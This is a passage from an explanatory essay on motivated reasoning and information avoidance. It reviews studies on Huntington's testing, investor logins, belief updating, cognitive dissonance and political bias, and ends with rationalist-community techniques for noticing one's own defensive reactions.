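Oster and colleagues explain this with a trade-off much like Engelmann's. An untested person can enjoy hoping for a healthy future, and a positive result would end that. As the signs build up, planning for the wrong future does more harm, which would explain why people with more signs were more likely to take the test. On this account, declining the test can be a reasonable choice. But it assumes the same kind of weighing, and that assumption failed when Engelmann and colleagues varied the pay. Oster and colleagues say that people needn't literally choose their beliefs, and may ignore signs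 that contradict them.

Other explanations could account for some of the optimism. The examiners never told participants their findings, so participants had less to go on. Oster and colleagues partly allowed for this in their analysis. They also considered whether the disease had confused people, but argued that confusion wouldn't make everyone err towards hope, and that people with few signs were also slow to revise their estimates. But Huntington's can also make people less aware of their own symptoms, which would make their estimates more hopeful. *Impaired awareness in Huntington disease*, a later paper, examines this problem and discusses Oster and colleagues' findings. Some people may also have avoided testing for practical reasons. Many who took the test paid for it themselves, probably to keep the result from their insurers.

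The widest survey of such behaviour is a meta-analysis by Offer, Oglanova and colleagues (2025), *Prevalence and predictors of medical information avoidance*, which pooled the results of 92 studies and six further datasets covering 564,497 people in 25 countries. About 30% of people avoided medical information or were likely to. The figure for Huntington's was 40%, much lower than Oster's 93% who went untested. This is probably partly because the meta-analysis also counts what people say they would do, and people are more willing to accept a hypothetical test than a real one.

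Anxious people avoided information only slightly more than others (a correlation of 0.14), a smaller difference than we would expect if dread were the main reason for avoidance. How threatening people found the illness had zero correlation with avoidance. Fear of being judged by others (0.36, though from only three studies) and feeling overloaded with information (0.26) predicted avoidance better. People who felt able to manage their health avoided less (−0.28), as did people who trusted the medical system (−0.25). The correlation with anxiety ranged from −0.25 in one study to 0.67 in another, so anxiety may lead some people to see a doctor and others to stay away. These results give only modest reason to expect that calming people down, for example with mindfulness training, would reduce avoidance.

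These studies mostly compare different people, so they don't show whether a particular person avoids a subject more when it frightens them. A general anxiety questionnaire would be a poor way to detect a fearful reaction to a particular subject. *Asymmetric Anticipatory Emotions and Economic Preferences* (2026) comes closer by measuring dread of future losses separately from the pleasure of looking forward to gains. It finds that dread is stronger than this pleasure and suggests that people who especially dislike feeling dread may seek less health information.

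Avoiding information isn't always a failure of reasoning. *Healthcare Information Avoidance in the Context of Caring for a Child*, a review about families facing serious illness, warns that doctors can mistake a parent's way of coping for denial. It also points out that passive avoidance, such as not asking a question, is hard to detect because an observer would have to know the motive. Hicks et al. (2024) argue in *Information avoidance* that avoiding information often does people good. Declining a test for an incurable disease may be one such case, but it is harder to defend someone who declines the test and then estimates their risk at zero.

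### Investors who don't look

Investors offer a cleaner test because computers record each time they check their accounts. In *Financial Attention*, Sicherman, Loewenstein and colleagues (2015) studied 100,000 American retirement accounts at the investment company Vanguard during 2007 and 2008. The number of people logging in was 9.5% lower on the day after the Dow Jones index of share prices fell than on the day after it rose. The researchers call this the ostrich effect.

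These investors already had a good idea of how the market had done, since the Dow is widely reported, but they avoided seeing the effect on their own savings. Trading can hardly explain when they logged in, because the typical account holder logged in on 36 days in two years and traded on only one. People who held only bonds logged in *more* when shares fell, when their own decision looked comparatively wise. A general loss of interest in finance on bad days can't easily explain that.

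The effect did not hold after market falls of more than about 3% in a day, when people went back to checking their accounts. Logins were also high during the crash of autumn 2008. Sicherman and colleagues also mention that a smaller sample of investors had given mixed results. Not looking may have helped some people, because investors who showed the ostrich effect traded less in falling markets and so had less opportunity to sell in a panic.

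Investors who avoided information in 2007 also tended to avoid it in 2008. This suggests a fairly stable difference between people, as does the half-and-half comparison in Engelmann's experiments.

### The dispute over good news and bad news

Much of the best-known evidence for hopeful thinking comes from a task developed by the neuroscientist Tali Sharot and her colleagues. People estimate their own chance of suffering misfortunes such as burglary or card fraud. After each estimate they see the average risk for people like them, and later they estimate again. An average of 30% is good news for someone who said 40% and bad news for someone who said 20%. In Sharot's studies, people revised their estimates more after good news than after bad.

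Shah and colleagues objected in 2016 that rational people could produce the same result. Suppose you think the average person has a 40% chance of being burgled, but put your own chance at 20% because you live on the fourth floor. You then learn that the average is 30%. Sharot's scoring counts this as bad news, because 30 is more than 20, and treats any reduction in your estimate as a move in the wrong direction. But the average is lower than you thought, so if living on the fourth floor reduces your odds as much as you assumed, your own estimate should fall to about 14%. The scoring would make you look as if you had resisted bad news, even though your reasoning was sound.

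Shah and colleagues also tried pleasant events and found the opposite asymmetry, with larger revisions after bad news. Good news about a misfortune and bad news about a pleasant event both mean a lower probability, so both results could arise if the task somehow made people revise downwards more readily than upwards, whatever they hoped. In 2022 Burton and colleagues reported an asymmetry even for neutral events, where people have no outcome to hope for.

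Defenders of the optimistic bias have answered each point. *Optimistic update bias holds firm* reports that the bias remains when the news is classified differently, and that it appears for pleasant events once the experimenters correct two flaws in Shah's method. *Valence-Dependent Belief Updating* compared people's revisions with those a rational agent would make from the same starting estimates, and found the bias only in the people. In *There is no belief update bias for neutral events*, Garrett and Sharot (2023) asked 100 people about neutral everyday events, such as buying laundry detergent, and found no asymmetry in how they updated their beliefs.

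They also reanalysed Burton's data and argue that the asymmetry appears in the first of his team's four experiments but mostly does not recur in the others. That claim is a little too strong, because when they pooled all 500 people, one of their four measures still showed the asymmetry clearly and the other three only just missed the usual threshold. Sharot helped to create the original task, so a replication by people with no stake in the dispute would be more useful than another reply.

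*Is depression associated with reduced optimistic belief updating?* offers a possible middle position. Healthy people revised their estimates of misfortunes by 12.5 points after good news and 8.0 after bad, but revised their estimates of pleasant events by 7.8 points either way. This resembles the difference between losses and gains in Engelmann's fifth experiment, although in the depression study the difference between misfortunes and pleasant events was not statistically reliable.

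The dispute is unresolved, and it would be unwise to draw strong conclusions from this task. Engelmann's main finding doesn't depend on it. In that experiment, the experimenters decided which pattern was threatening, so people had no private knowledge that could make a hopeful answer rational.

### When threat makes people take in more bad news

In *Updating Beliefs under Perceived Threat*, Garrett, González-Garzón and colleagues (2018) found that people took in more bad news when they felt threatened, though one might expect them to resist it harder. They gave 19 people hard arithmetic problems and told them that at the end of the session they would have to give a speech on a surprise topic to a panel of judges. Another 16 people expected to write a short essay that nobody would judge. Everyone then did Sharot's task. The threatened group took in enough additional bad news to eliminate the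 bias towards good news. Among firefighters on duty, the more anxious ones also took in bad news better.

The laboratory groups were small, and the threatened group was already somewhat more anxious before it heard about the speech, though the researchers adjusted for this. Doubts about Sharot's task apply here too, but a flaw that affected both groups equally wouldn't explain why they differed. *Under Threat, Weaker Evidence Is Required to Reach Undesirable Conclusions* reported a similar result with a different task, in which people judged whether they were seeing more phones or more televisions, and one of the two answers was undesirable. Those expecting a stressful social event needed less evidence to reach the undesirable answer. They accumulated the negative evidence faster, but hadn't started out expecting that answer.

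*Defensive pessimism*, or expecting the worst so as to be less disappointed, also works against wishful thinking. Engelmann and colleagues measured it with statements such as "I spend lots of time imagining what could go wrong." People who agreed more with these statements tended to show less wishful thinking, but the link was weak and statistically reliable only among those who had found the instructions easy. Some of the people who leaned towards the threatening pattern may have been defensive pessimists.

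These results probably differ because the fears were about different things. In Engelmann's experiments the evidence bore directly on the feared event, so reading the patch as harmless brought relief. In Garrett's laboratory experiment the threat was a speech that the researchers had deliberately made unrelated to the task, so playing down the risk of burglary would not make the speech less frightening. People who are generally on edge may therefore become more alert to danger, while those who dread a particular answer tend to resist it.

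Whether people can do anything about the danger may also matter. Engelmann's participants could only wait for the shock, and people at risk of Huntington's can't prevent it, whereas someone who learns that burglary is common can buy a better lock. In the meta-analysis, people avoided information about diabetes, which doctors can treat, less often than information about Huntington's (24% against 40%), though both estimates are uncertain, and the true figures could be close. How clear the bad news is probably matters too. An investor gains little comfort from not logging in once share prices have fallen far enough and every newspaper has reported it.

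No experiment has yet compared these explanations directly, for instance by giving the same people a related threat on some rounds and an unrelated one on others, or by letting some of them pay to cancel the shock. Without such a test, the distinction between dreading an answer and being on edge in general is a reasonable guess. If it is right, being nervous about a talk that afternoon may make the tutoring researcher quicker to believe her colleague about the script. She has more reason to be wary of the jolt she feels when he mentions the double counting.

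## Experiments on defensiveness and disagreement

The tilted patches in Engelmann's experiments came with no argument for either answer. Someone who contradicts you usually does offer an argument, which makes disagreement harder to study. When the tutoring researcher rejects her colleague's point about the script, she may do so because it is unpleasant to hear. Or she may find the point weak and be annoyed that he raised it, in which case her discomfort doesn't influence her judgment. She probably couldn't tell which. Experimenters have therefore tried to change the discomfort while keeping the disagreement the same.

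Kunda's best evidence that feelings steer reasoning came from research on *cognitive dissonance*, the discomfort people feel when their thoughts are inconsistent, which pushes them to remove the inconsistency. Festinger set out the theory in 1957. Kunda's evidence looks weaker now than it did when she wrote.

### Blaming the pill

In a typical experiment, students write an essay in favour of a policy they oppose. The experimenter reminds some of them that they are free to refuse and tells the others to start. According to the theory, students who agreed to write feel more discomfort because they can't use a lack of choice as an excuse for writing things they don't believe. They can relieve that discomfort by coming to like the policy a little.

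Zanna and Cooper (1974), in *Dissonance and the pill*, gave 77 male first-year students a placebo before they wrote the essay, supposedly for a separate experiment. They told one group that the pill would make them tense, another that it would relax them, and a third that it would have no side effects. In the third group, students who had freely agreed to write moved further towards the essay's position than students who had no choice. This difference almost vanished among students who expected to feel tense, and it grew among those who expected to feel relaxed. Presumably, students who expected tension could blame the pill for their unease, while those who felt uneasy despite expecting to relax had to conclude that the essay really bothered them.

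The experiment helps test causation because each student heard a randomly chosen description of the pill, while the essay conflicted with students' opinions equally in every group. If tension had merely accompanied the change of opinion, giving students a different explanation for the tension should not have affected how much their opinions changed.

According to Mende-Siedlecki and Van Bavel, who describe the experiment for teaching purposes, students who expected the pill to relax them reported less tension than students who expected no side effects. The group that expected to relax thus reported the least tension but showed the largest effect. These students may have been reporting what they had been told to expect.

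*Dissonance Arousal* (Croyle and Cooper, 1983) describes a 1978 experiment in which Cooper, Zanna and Taves gave students a sedative, a placebo or an amphetamine. All the students believed they were taking a placebo. Among those who had freely agreed to write the essay, the amphetamine increased the change of opinion and the sedative reduced it. The amphetamine also changed the opinions of students who'd had no choice, perhaps because they mistook its effects for discomfort about the essay. But amphetamines also make people more alert, so these students may have persuaded themselves by writing better arguments.

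Croyle and Cooper then measured arousal directly. In their first experiment, 30 Princeton students wrote about banning alcohol on campus. Those who freely argued for the ban moved 7.2 points towards it on a 31-point scale, compared with about 2.5 points in each of two comparison groups. A second experiment repeated the procedure with electrodes on students' fingers. Those who freely argued for the ban had more of the small changes in skin conductance that indicate arousal (8.1 on average, against 4.6 and 5.5 in the comparison groups), but this time they didn't change their opinions. Croyle and Cooper suggested that the students had blamed their arousal on the recording equipment. That may be right, but it's difficult to test a theory that can explain arousal both with and without a change of opinion.

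Elkin and Leippe (1986) found both arousal and a change of opinion in the same students, but the arousal didn't decline afterwards, which is hard to explain if people change their minds to calm down. Losch and Cacioppo (1990), in *Cognitive dissonance may enhance sympathetic tonus*, concluded that people change their attitudes to reduce negative feeling rather than arousal itself. If so, a negative feeling could be a clue to motivated reasoning even without physical signs such as a racing heart.

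### The replication by 39 laboratories

Many of these experiments had only about ten people in each group. Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024) based a much larger study, *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, on Croyle and Cooper's first experiment. It included 4,898 students at 39 laboratories in 19 countries. Reviewers approved the design and main analyses before anyone collected data. At most of the universities, two groups had up to five minutes to write arguments for raising their own tuition fees. A third group wrote about other policies that the university should look into, which didn't require them to argue against their own opinions.

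| What students wrote | Reminded they could refuse | How free they felt to refuse (1–9) | Change in support for the policy (9-point scale) | How uncomfortable they felt (1–5) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Arguments for the unpopular policy | Yes | 6.50 | +1.00 | 2.13 |
| Arguments for the unpopular policy | No | 4.44 | +0.97 | 2.16 |
| Suggestions for other policies | Yes | 6.91 | +0.47 | 1.87 |

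The reminder made students feel freer, but it didn't make them change their opinions any further. In this experiment, the difference between students who were free to refuse and students who weren't was about 0.02 standard deviations. In Croyle and Cooper's experiment, the effect was about 2.4 standard deviations, which is very large for psychology.

Students who argued for the policy became slightly more favourable to it, by about half a point, than those who wrote about other policies, and they felt more uncomfortable. This fits Festinger's original idea that inconsistency itself is unpleasant and makes people adjust their opinions. But people can also persuade themselves just by thinking up arguments, which doesn't require discomfort.

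Critics replied that the students without a reminder may still have felt fairly free, since their average of 4.44 is close to the middle of the scale. Consent forms now stress that participation is voluntary, so it may be harder to make anyone feel they have no choice. Pauer and colleagues (2024), in *From the Illusion of Choice to Actual Control*, reanalysed the data and found that students who argued for the unpopular policy shifted towards it only if they reported feeling free.

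Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024) replied for the replication team in *When Replication Fails*. They pointed out that students with strong opinions may both feel less free when they have to argue against those opinions and be less likely to change them, which would produce Pauer's result without any dissonance. They also found nine earlier studies in which researchers had counted the results as support for the theory, even though the supposedly unfree group had felt even freer than the one in the replication.

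Their search of the earlier literature is probably more damaging than the replication. In about a hundred experiments of this kind, the median group had 13.5 people, and none of the researchers had registered their plans in advance. An experiment needs about 86 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of typical size for social psychology, and the largest of the earlier ones had only 70. A long run of positive results from such small groups suggests that many failures went unpublished.

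Zanna and Cooper's main result was that a difference between students with and without a choice disappeared when they could blame a pill. The much larger study by Sleegers and colleagues didn't find that difference at all. Sleegers and colleagues didn't repeat the pill or drug experiments, and they don't think they have disproved dissonance theory. But Kunda's argument from these experiments is therefore a good deal weaker than it looked in 1990. Steele and Liu's essay experiments on self-affirmation, or reflecting on one's values, are also weaker evidence than they looked then. They had between 6 and 13 people per group.

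### Blaming the room

Dissonance experiments study people's discomfort with their own behaviour, but a later pair of experiments applied Zanna and Cooper's method to disagreement. People read scientific studies that contradicted their beliefs, and half of them could blame any bad feeling on poor conditions in the room (in the first experiment) or caffeinated water (in the second). That half rated the studies' methods more favourably than the others did. In the second experiment, the excuse made no difference to the ratings of people who read studies that confirmed their beliefs, so it hadn't simply made everyone more generous.

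This is fairly direct evidence that discomfort lowers people's opinion of unwelcome research. It also suggests that this may happen because people treat an unpleasant feeling as a sign that something is wrong with the study, just as the researcher might take her jolt as a sign that her colleague is being careless. But after what happened to the essay experiments, it would be unwise to rely on this result until someone repeats it with many more people.

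Most other evidence comes from measuring feelings instead of changing them. In 1996 Zuwerink and Devine had people who supported letting gay people serve in the military listen to a message opposing it. People who considered the issue important resisted the message more, and both their irritation and their critical thoughts helped explain why. In 1997 Munro and Ditto gave made-up studies that supported or contradicted a stereotype of gay people to two groups, one more prejudiced than the other. Both groups found the studies that matched their views more convincing, and their emotional reactions statistically accounted for part of this difference.

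In a *mediation analysis* of this kind, researchers measure how much of an effect remains when they compare people with the same level of feeling. Suppose opponents of an argument rate it four points lower than supporters do. If the gap is only two points among equally irritated people, irritation "explains" half of it. But people weren't randomly assigned to be irritated. A teacher who marks a careless essay gets irritated because it is careless, and an analysis of her marks would make irritation look like the cause of the low grade. Strong conviction could also produce both the irritation and the low rating. So these studies show that feeling and judgment go together even when everyone has heard the same message, but they can't show which came first.

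Mediation analysis can at least provide evidence against an explanation. Vaidis and colleagues used it on their own data to test whether discomfort explained their result. Students who had argued for the unpopular policy were 0.46 points more favourable to it than students who had written about other policies. If discomfort had caused this gap, it should have shrunk when the researchers controlled for discomfort, but it grew slightly, to 0.51. Among the students who had argued for the policy, those who felt more uncomfortable were less favourable to it afterwards. This may be because changing one's mind relieves the discomfort, or because people with firmer opinions both disliked the task more and changed less.

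In another experiment, Jacks and Cameron gave people a persuasive message about the death penalty and had them list their thoughts. People who argued back or felt worse about the message changed their minds less. Attacking the source was among the most common responses, even though people in earlier surveys had said they didn't like doing this. The tutoring researcher did it too when she reflected that her colleague isn't much of a programmer. People who try to catch themselves being defensive may easily miss this habit, since they don't think they have it.

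Two well-known brain-scan studies provide less evidence than their fame suggests. Westen and colleagues (2006) scanned 30 committed party supporters, all men, as they read statements in which their own presidential candidate appeared to contradict himself. Activity increased in regions associated with emotion but changed little in regions associated with deliberate reasoning. Kaplan and colleagues (2016) scanned 40 people with strong liberal views as they read arguments against their beliefs. Those who changed their minds least had more activity in the amygdala and the insula, two regions often linked with negative feeling. But the insula also responds to tastes, pain and the sensation of one's own heartbeat, so activity there is a poor guide to what someone felt. Both studies were also small, and a correlation with brain activity has the same weakness as a correlation with reported irritation.

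### Anger and anxiety

"Discomfort" covers several emotions that may affect thinking differently. The political scientist George Marcus and his colleagues argue in their *affective intelligence theory* that people mostly rely on habits such as party loyalty. Anxiety signals something unfamiliar or threatening, so people stop and look for information. Anger at a familiar opponent makes them rely on their habits more.

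Anger plausibly makes people less open to opposing arguments than anxiety does. People tend to get angry when they know whom to blame and anxious when they don't know what will happen, and someone who already has a culprit has little reason to keep looking. In a 2010 experiment, MacKuen, Marcus and colleagues gave people an unsettling political news story and let them read further. Anxious readers looked at more of the other side's arguments and were more willing to compromise, while angry readers mostly stuck to their own side.

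Suhay and Erisen (2018) studied *biased assimilation*, the tendency to judge evidence more favourably when it agrees with one's existing opinion. They measured several emotions and found that anger helped explain why people rejected political arguments they disagreed with, while anxiety did not. Like Zuwerink and Devine's, this is a mediation analysis, so it cannot rule out the reverse explanation, that people became angry because they thought the arguments were bad.

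Brian Weeks (2015) had people write about a political issue in a way that made them angry or anxious, then showed them false claims that favoured one party. Angry people were more likely to believe claims that favoured their own party. Anxious people sometimes relied less on party loyalty and more on the information in front of them. Corrections made both groups' beliefs more accurate.

Anxiety doesn't reliably make people fair-minded. Gadarian and Albertson (2014) found that people who had been made anxious about immigration paid more attention to threatening news and agreed with it more. Similarly, people in Garrett's laboratory who expected to give a speech took in more bad news. Ladd and Lenz (2008) disputed older survey evidence that anxious voters rely less on party loyalty, arguing that voters may say a candidate makes them anxious because they already dislike him.

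The difference between anger and anxiety is probably real, but it is much less certain than it is in the theory, and it depends on what people are anxious about. Engelmann's volunteers, who dreaded a particular answer, tended to see the other one. Anxious citizens in the political experiments usually had a threat to learn about, and could do so without giving up anything they valued.

### Are people just using what they already believe?

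A more basic objection is that much of what looks like motivated reasoning in politics might involve no motive. In *The Truth About Denial*, Bardon (2020) counts a person as in denial only if they wouldn't hold the belief without some emotional need for it. To show that a belief depends on such a need, researchers have to change what people want to be true without changing what they expect to be true. Many of the best-known experiments don't do this.

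In a classic experiment, reported in *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization*, Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979) gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty two made-up studies, one finding that it deters murder and one finding that it doesn't. For some readers they swapped the two studies' methods, so that each method appeared with both findings. Both sides thought the study that supported their view was better done.

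In *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020) object that experimenters who switch a study's result from welcome to unwelcome usually also switch it from expected to surprising. Readers might doubt a study because its result surprised them, regardless of what they had hoped it would find. Experiments that switch which party endorses a policy have a similar problem, because people who have agreed with a party in the past can reasonably treat its endorsement as information about the policy. The notes to a podcast interview with Tappin, *How does your identity influence what you believe*, describe the rival explanation as "plain old boring prior beliefs".

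A calculation shows how far such beliefs could go. Suppose someone is 80% sure that the death penalty deters murder, and reads a study whose method is equally likely to be sound or worthless. A sound method gets the right answer nine times in ten, and a worthless one half the time. The chance that a sound study would find no deterrence is

0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.26,

while a worthless study would find it half the time. If the study does find no deterrence, the reader should therefore put the chance that its method is sound at 0.26 / (0.26 + 0.5), or about 34%. If it finds deterrence, the same calculation gives about 60%. So a reader with no wishes either way would rate the same method very differently depending on its result. MacCoun (1998) likewise accepts that biased interpretation can be defensible, as long as people make the conditions explicit.

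One reply, associated with the legal scholar Dan Kahan, is that this counts the same belief twice. Under Bayes' rule, people combine what they believed before with the weight of the new evidence, and the prior belief shouldn't determine that weight. This objection is right when people already know how reliable a source is, but when they have to judge its reliability from what it reports, as in the example above, their prior beliefs can properly affect how far they trust it.

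But prior beliefs can't explain everything. In the example, the reader's confidence in deterrence should still fall after an unwelcome study, from 80% to about 63%. After one study on each side, it should return to 80%, and an opponent who started at 20% should also end at 20%. In Lord's experiment, people who had read both studies said that they had become more extreme, which this simple model doesn't predict. However, they were estimating their own change of opinion, which people don't do very well. In three large survey experiments, Guess and Coppock found that people on both sides generally moved in the direction of the evidence.

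In a better test, published in 2024, the economist Michael Thaler asked Americans politically charged questions with numerical answers. They gave guesses that they thought were equally likely to be too high or too low. Each person then received a message saying that the true answer was higher, or lower, than their guess. The message came from one of two sources chosen at random, one that always told the truth and one that never did. By the person's own estimate, each source was equally likely to say "higher" or "lower". The message therefore revealed nothing about its source, and everyone should have put the chance that it was truthful at 50%. Instead, people put more trust in messages that favoured their own party. Their expectations can't easily account for this, because Thaler built the messages around their guesses, which already reflected those expectations.

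Thaler's result is good evidence that political motives affect judgment, but it doesn't show how much they matter outside the laboratory, where people also differ in what they already know and whom they trust. During the COVID-19 pandemic, people who scored higher on tests of reasoning held fewer false beliefs about the virus, among both Democrats and Republicans. Scepticism about the virus was strongly related to which news outlets people trusted. So two people may disagree bitterly because they have heard different things. The wish for a valid understanding can also make people resist persuasion. *Attitude Change*, Wood's (2000) review of research on persuasion, lists this among the motives for resistance, along with concerns about oneself and other people.

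The dispute is still open, partly because the two sides agree on more than they seem to. *Seeing the same evidence differently* (2026), a study of how Americans judge scientific experts, treats biased assimilation as well established and examines whether it is stronger when people see an issue as moral. Tappin could accept that biased assimilation occurs and still doubt that motives cause it. The 2025 review by Hutmacher and colleagues also leaves the explanation open.

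The tutoring researcher is in much the same position as Lord's readers. If her scripts have nearly always been right, she has some reason to doubt her colleague even if she has no emotional reaction to what he says. It would be stronger evidence of motivated reasoning if he had found an error, correcting it made her result look stronger, and she had believed him at once.

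## Noticing the reaction, and how well people can do it

The tutoring researcher can use her jolt as a clue only if she notices it. In most of the experiments described so far, participants did not have to notice their emotions, because the experimenters detected the influence of fear or anger by comparing groups. She can observe only herself, and must do so in the middle of a conversation. Teachers of these methods have collected signs to look for and ways to practise spotting them. But psychologists have found that people are often wrong about why they think what they think, which raises the question of how far anyone can trust such observations.

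### Signs at the time and signs afterwards

In *SotW*, a 2012 "skill of the week" post, the Center for Applied Rationality offered readers prizes for inventing exercises against motivated thinking. The post lists several experiences that should prompt people to check their reasoning. Someone may glimpse an argument they dislike and sweep it aside, or find a conclusion unacceptable and immediately start producing arguments against it. They may attack a new idea, or defend an old one, before they have had time to consider it.

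These things happen within a second or two. Other signs last longer or appear later:

| When | Sign | How it might look in the researcher's case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At the moment | Glimpsing an argument and sweeping it aside | She pictures the line of the script that counts children, then stops picturing it |
| At the moment | Instantly attacking a new idea or defending an old one | "I checked that" |
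| At the moment | Bodily tension | Her stomach tightens and her shoulders rise |
| In the next few minutes | A changed subject | She asks about his grant application |
| In the next few minutes | Lost curiosity | She doesn't ask which children he means |
| In the next few minutes | A hurried decision | She tells him to go ahead and reuse the data |
| That evening or later | New reasons for an old conclusion | Two referees passed the paper |

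One reader of the post objected that a flinch is too brief to catch and that the rationalization after it soon feels normal, so exercises should teach people to look for what follows the flinch. This is good advice for a beginner. The researcher's jolt lasts a second, but her conversation with her colleague about his grant may last ten minutes, and she can still remember it that evening. Salamon's own main alarm is also of this kind, since she notices in the middle of a discussion that she has no urge to find out the answer.

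The later signs are easier to catch, but they have more innocent explanations. People change the subject because they are bored or because lunch is nearly over, and nobody is curious about everything. Lost curiosity is stronger evidence of motivated reasoning when the researcher would normally be curious. For example, if she heard that someone else's script counted children twice, she would probably want to know how it happened.

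Haste is a less obvious sign. *Tortoise Report 1* (2015) is a blogger's log of a week spent learning to respond better to mistakes. The blogger played 2048, a number puzzle, and clicked a knitting counter after each error of judgment. The blogger had expected a sinking feeling in the stomach and chest, but usually tried to ignore the mistake, which felt like avoiding eye contact, and then made a hasty move that was more likely to be another mistake. The sinking feeling came only when the attempt to ignore the mistake failed. If other people are similar, those who wait for a strong unpleasant feeling will mostly notice their failed attempts to ignore mistakes.

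Salamon also watches for situations in which anyone might rationalize, such as when her status is at stake, and for phrases such as "No, I really believe that." Yudkowsky has never trained himself to notice such phrases, because he expects he would just learn to stop using them. He also worries about treating whole situations as suspect. He says that once someone raises the suspicion of rationalization, sometimes no amount of evidence or sound argument can remove it.

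Some people may have little to notice because they rarely rationalize. When CFAR first taught a session on rationalization, several participants had no idea what the word meant, even after examples like a woman who says she is buying a whole chocolate cake to support the sugar industry. CFAR suggested that some people feel little need to justify themselves. They break a diet and perhaps feel guilty, but make no excuse. However, when a member of the LessWrong community asked ten friends about the idea, all of them recognized it immediately. The puzzled participants may also have been rationalizing without noticing, and an interviewer can't distinguish people who do that from people who don't rationalize.

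### Planning to notice

A *trigger-action plan* is a rehearsed rule of the form "when I notice X, I will do Y". CFAR's handbook chapter *Trigger-Action Planning* gives four steps: choose a goal, find a trigger that will occur naturally, choose an action, and rehearse the link between them. The researcher's plan might look like this:

- Goal: to hear about problems with my own work.
- Trigger: my stomach tightens when someone mentions a possible error.
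- Action: I write down what they said, in their words.
- Rehearsal: I close my eyes and imagine the lunch table, the remark, the tightness and my hand reaching for the notebook. I do this ten times.
- Second plan, in case I miss the first trigger: when I hear myself say "I checked that", I write down what I was checking for.

The action is small so that the researcher will do it rather than skip it and feel guilty. CFAR used to suggest plans such as "when I touch the door handle, I will take the stairs". When it followed up with participants, it found that many had instead learned to touch the handle and then feel guilty all the way up in the lift. It now suggests that people only look towards the stairs, which reminds them that they have a choice. If the researcher planned to recheck the whole script whenever she felt a jolt, she might likewise learn to feel guilty whenever a colleague mentioned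 data. Writing down a sentence takes a few seconds, and she will still have it after she has forgotten the remark, which was the purpose of Darwin's rule.

Good evidence supports plans of this sort, which psychologists call implementation intentions. A meta-analysis of 94 studies with 8,461 participants found that they improved results by an average of 0.65 standard deviations, so the average person with a plan did better than about 74% of those without one. But a plan can work only if the person notices the trigger. A flinch is much harder to notice than a door handle that is there every morning, so the average probably overstates how much a plan triggered by a flinch would help.

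The chapter advises people who realise they have missed a trigger to reward themselves for noticing, even late. Scolding themselves makes noticing unpleasant, and may leave them with an ugh field about their own flinches.

To write a good trigger, people need to know what their own reaction feels like. *Training Regime Day 8*, a LessWrong post, compares this to picking mushrooms, which are hard to see because they are brown and so is the forest floor. Pickers study the first one they find from all sides, and then the others become easier to spot. The post describes the method in four steps:

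1. Pick a feeling to notice. The writer chose defensiveness.
2. Recall past occasions and work out what the feeling was like. The writer remembered a raised voice, flushed skin and an urge to snap at people, like a small dog yapping on a lead.
3. Resolve to mark the feeling with a physical gesture, such as rubbing the fingers of one hand together. A gesture is easier to notice than a feeling.
4. Make the gesture when the feeling comes, and correct the description if it felt different from what you expected.

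Once the writer had thought of the dog, the defensiveness dissolved whenever it began. The post says that this doesn't generally happen.

### Counting reactions and writing them on cards

*Naturalist Collection* adds a daily count to the gesture. People keep a tally in a notebook or on a knitting counter and try to beat their highest score. At first they usually recognise the experience only when they think back over the day or the week, and these instances count too. With practice they notice it moments afterwards, then while it is happening, and sometimes just before it starts. They continue until the daily count levels off, which takes between a week and a few months.

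*Naturalist Collection* reports that rewarding yourself for noticing anger rarely makes you angry more often. It says its evidence comes from a small number of people who were keen on the method, and it advises anyone who does get angry more often to stop.

The counts are hard to interpret. Suppose the researcher flinches ten times a day and notices two of the flinches. If her count later rises to six, she can't tell from the count alone whether she is noticing more or flinching more. A second observer would help. Suppose that over a month of meetings she records 6 of her own defensive replies and a friendly colleague records 10, of which 4 are also on her list. She has caught 40% of the ones he heard. If she catches 40% of all her defensive replies, she made about 15. The true number is probably higher, because the replies they both notice are likely to be the most obvious ones. The estimate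 also leaves out the flinches she keeps to herself, since her colleague can't hear them.

*Developing object permanence around flinches* describes a way to use cards for flinches that keep coming back. Eden listed thoughts that were uncomfortable to think and put each on a card with the date. The researcher might write, "As of this May, I am uncomfortable with the idea that my script counts some children twice." Eden reviewed the cards with spaced repetition software, which shows each card again at intervals, but doesn't think the software mattered much. The title refers to the stage at which babies learn that a toy still exists when they can't see it.

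Eden advises people to remember that a thought is uncomfortable, and perhaps to ask what else they avoid thinking about because of it, without forcing themselves to consider the thought itself. This makes the method gentle and the card easy to write honestly, because the sentence on it is true whether or not the script contains an error. The method would suit the researcher six months later, when the jolt has gone and only a written record could remind her that she never opened the folder. But she can only make a card for a flinch she has noticed at least once, and Eden offers no evidence beyond personal experience.

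### Checking the body

CFAR also taught a class called "Againstness", which started from the idea that stress can impair both people's reasoning and their ability to notice the impairment. Someone who has had four beers may feel perfectly able to drive, and someone may shout "I'm not angry!" without noticing that they are shouting. Introspection is of little use in these cases because it is impaired too, so people need a more external check, like a breath test.

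The class proposed using the body. The *sympathetic nervous system* prepares people to fight or flee, by raising the heart rate and tensing the muscles, for example. The *parasympathetic nervous system* does roughly the opposite, and supports rest and digestion. Both are active all the time, so the class taught people to look for signs that the first was dominating the second:

- Posture: are you curled up or open? Are your shoulders hunched, or your arms protecting your stomach?
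- Breathing: is it deep and slow, or shallow?
- Muscle tension: are your jaw, hands or shoulders tight? Does your voice sound strained?
- Chest and stomach: does your chest feel tight, or your stomach flutter?

People differ in how they hold themselves, so the researcher would first have to check her body on ordinary days to learn what is normal for her. The class then taught ways of calming the body.

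The argument for checking outward signs is good, but the check is less objective than it sounds because the person under stress has to do it. At the workshops, an instructor put participants under stress and watched for the signs. One participant later listed some of them, such as hunched shoulders and a hand rubbing the neck, and doubted that people easily notice these in themselves.

Bodily tension has many causes, including exercise and excitement. The instructor who devised the class has since said that "againstness" was meant to describe a particular feeling of struggling against something, but that people came to use it for bodily arousal in general. Lifting an arm over your head increases sympathetic nervous system activity without producing that feeling. CFAR describes the underlying physiology as well established, and its own technique as plausible but open to disproof.

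The class also gave broader advice that doesn't depend on physiology. If everyone around you starts to sound stupid or malicious, you may be the one who isn't seeing clearly. You can check by asking how you would tell whether *someone else* was in that state, without access to their thoughts, and then applying the same test to yourself.

### Knowing a feeling and knowing its cause

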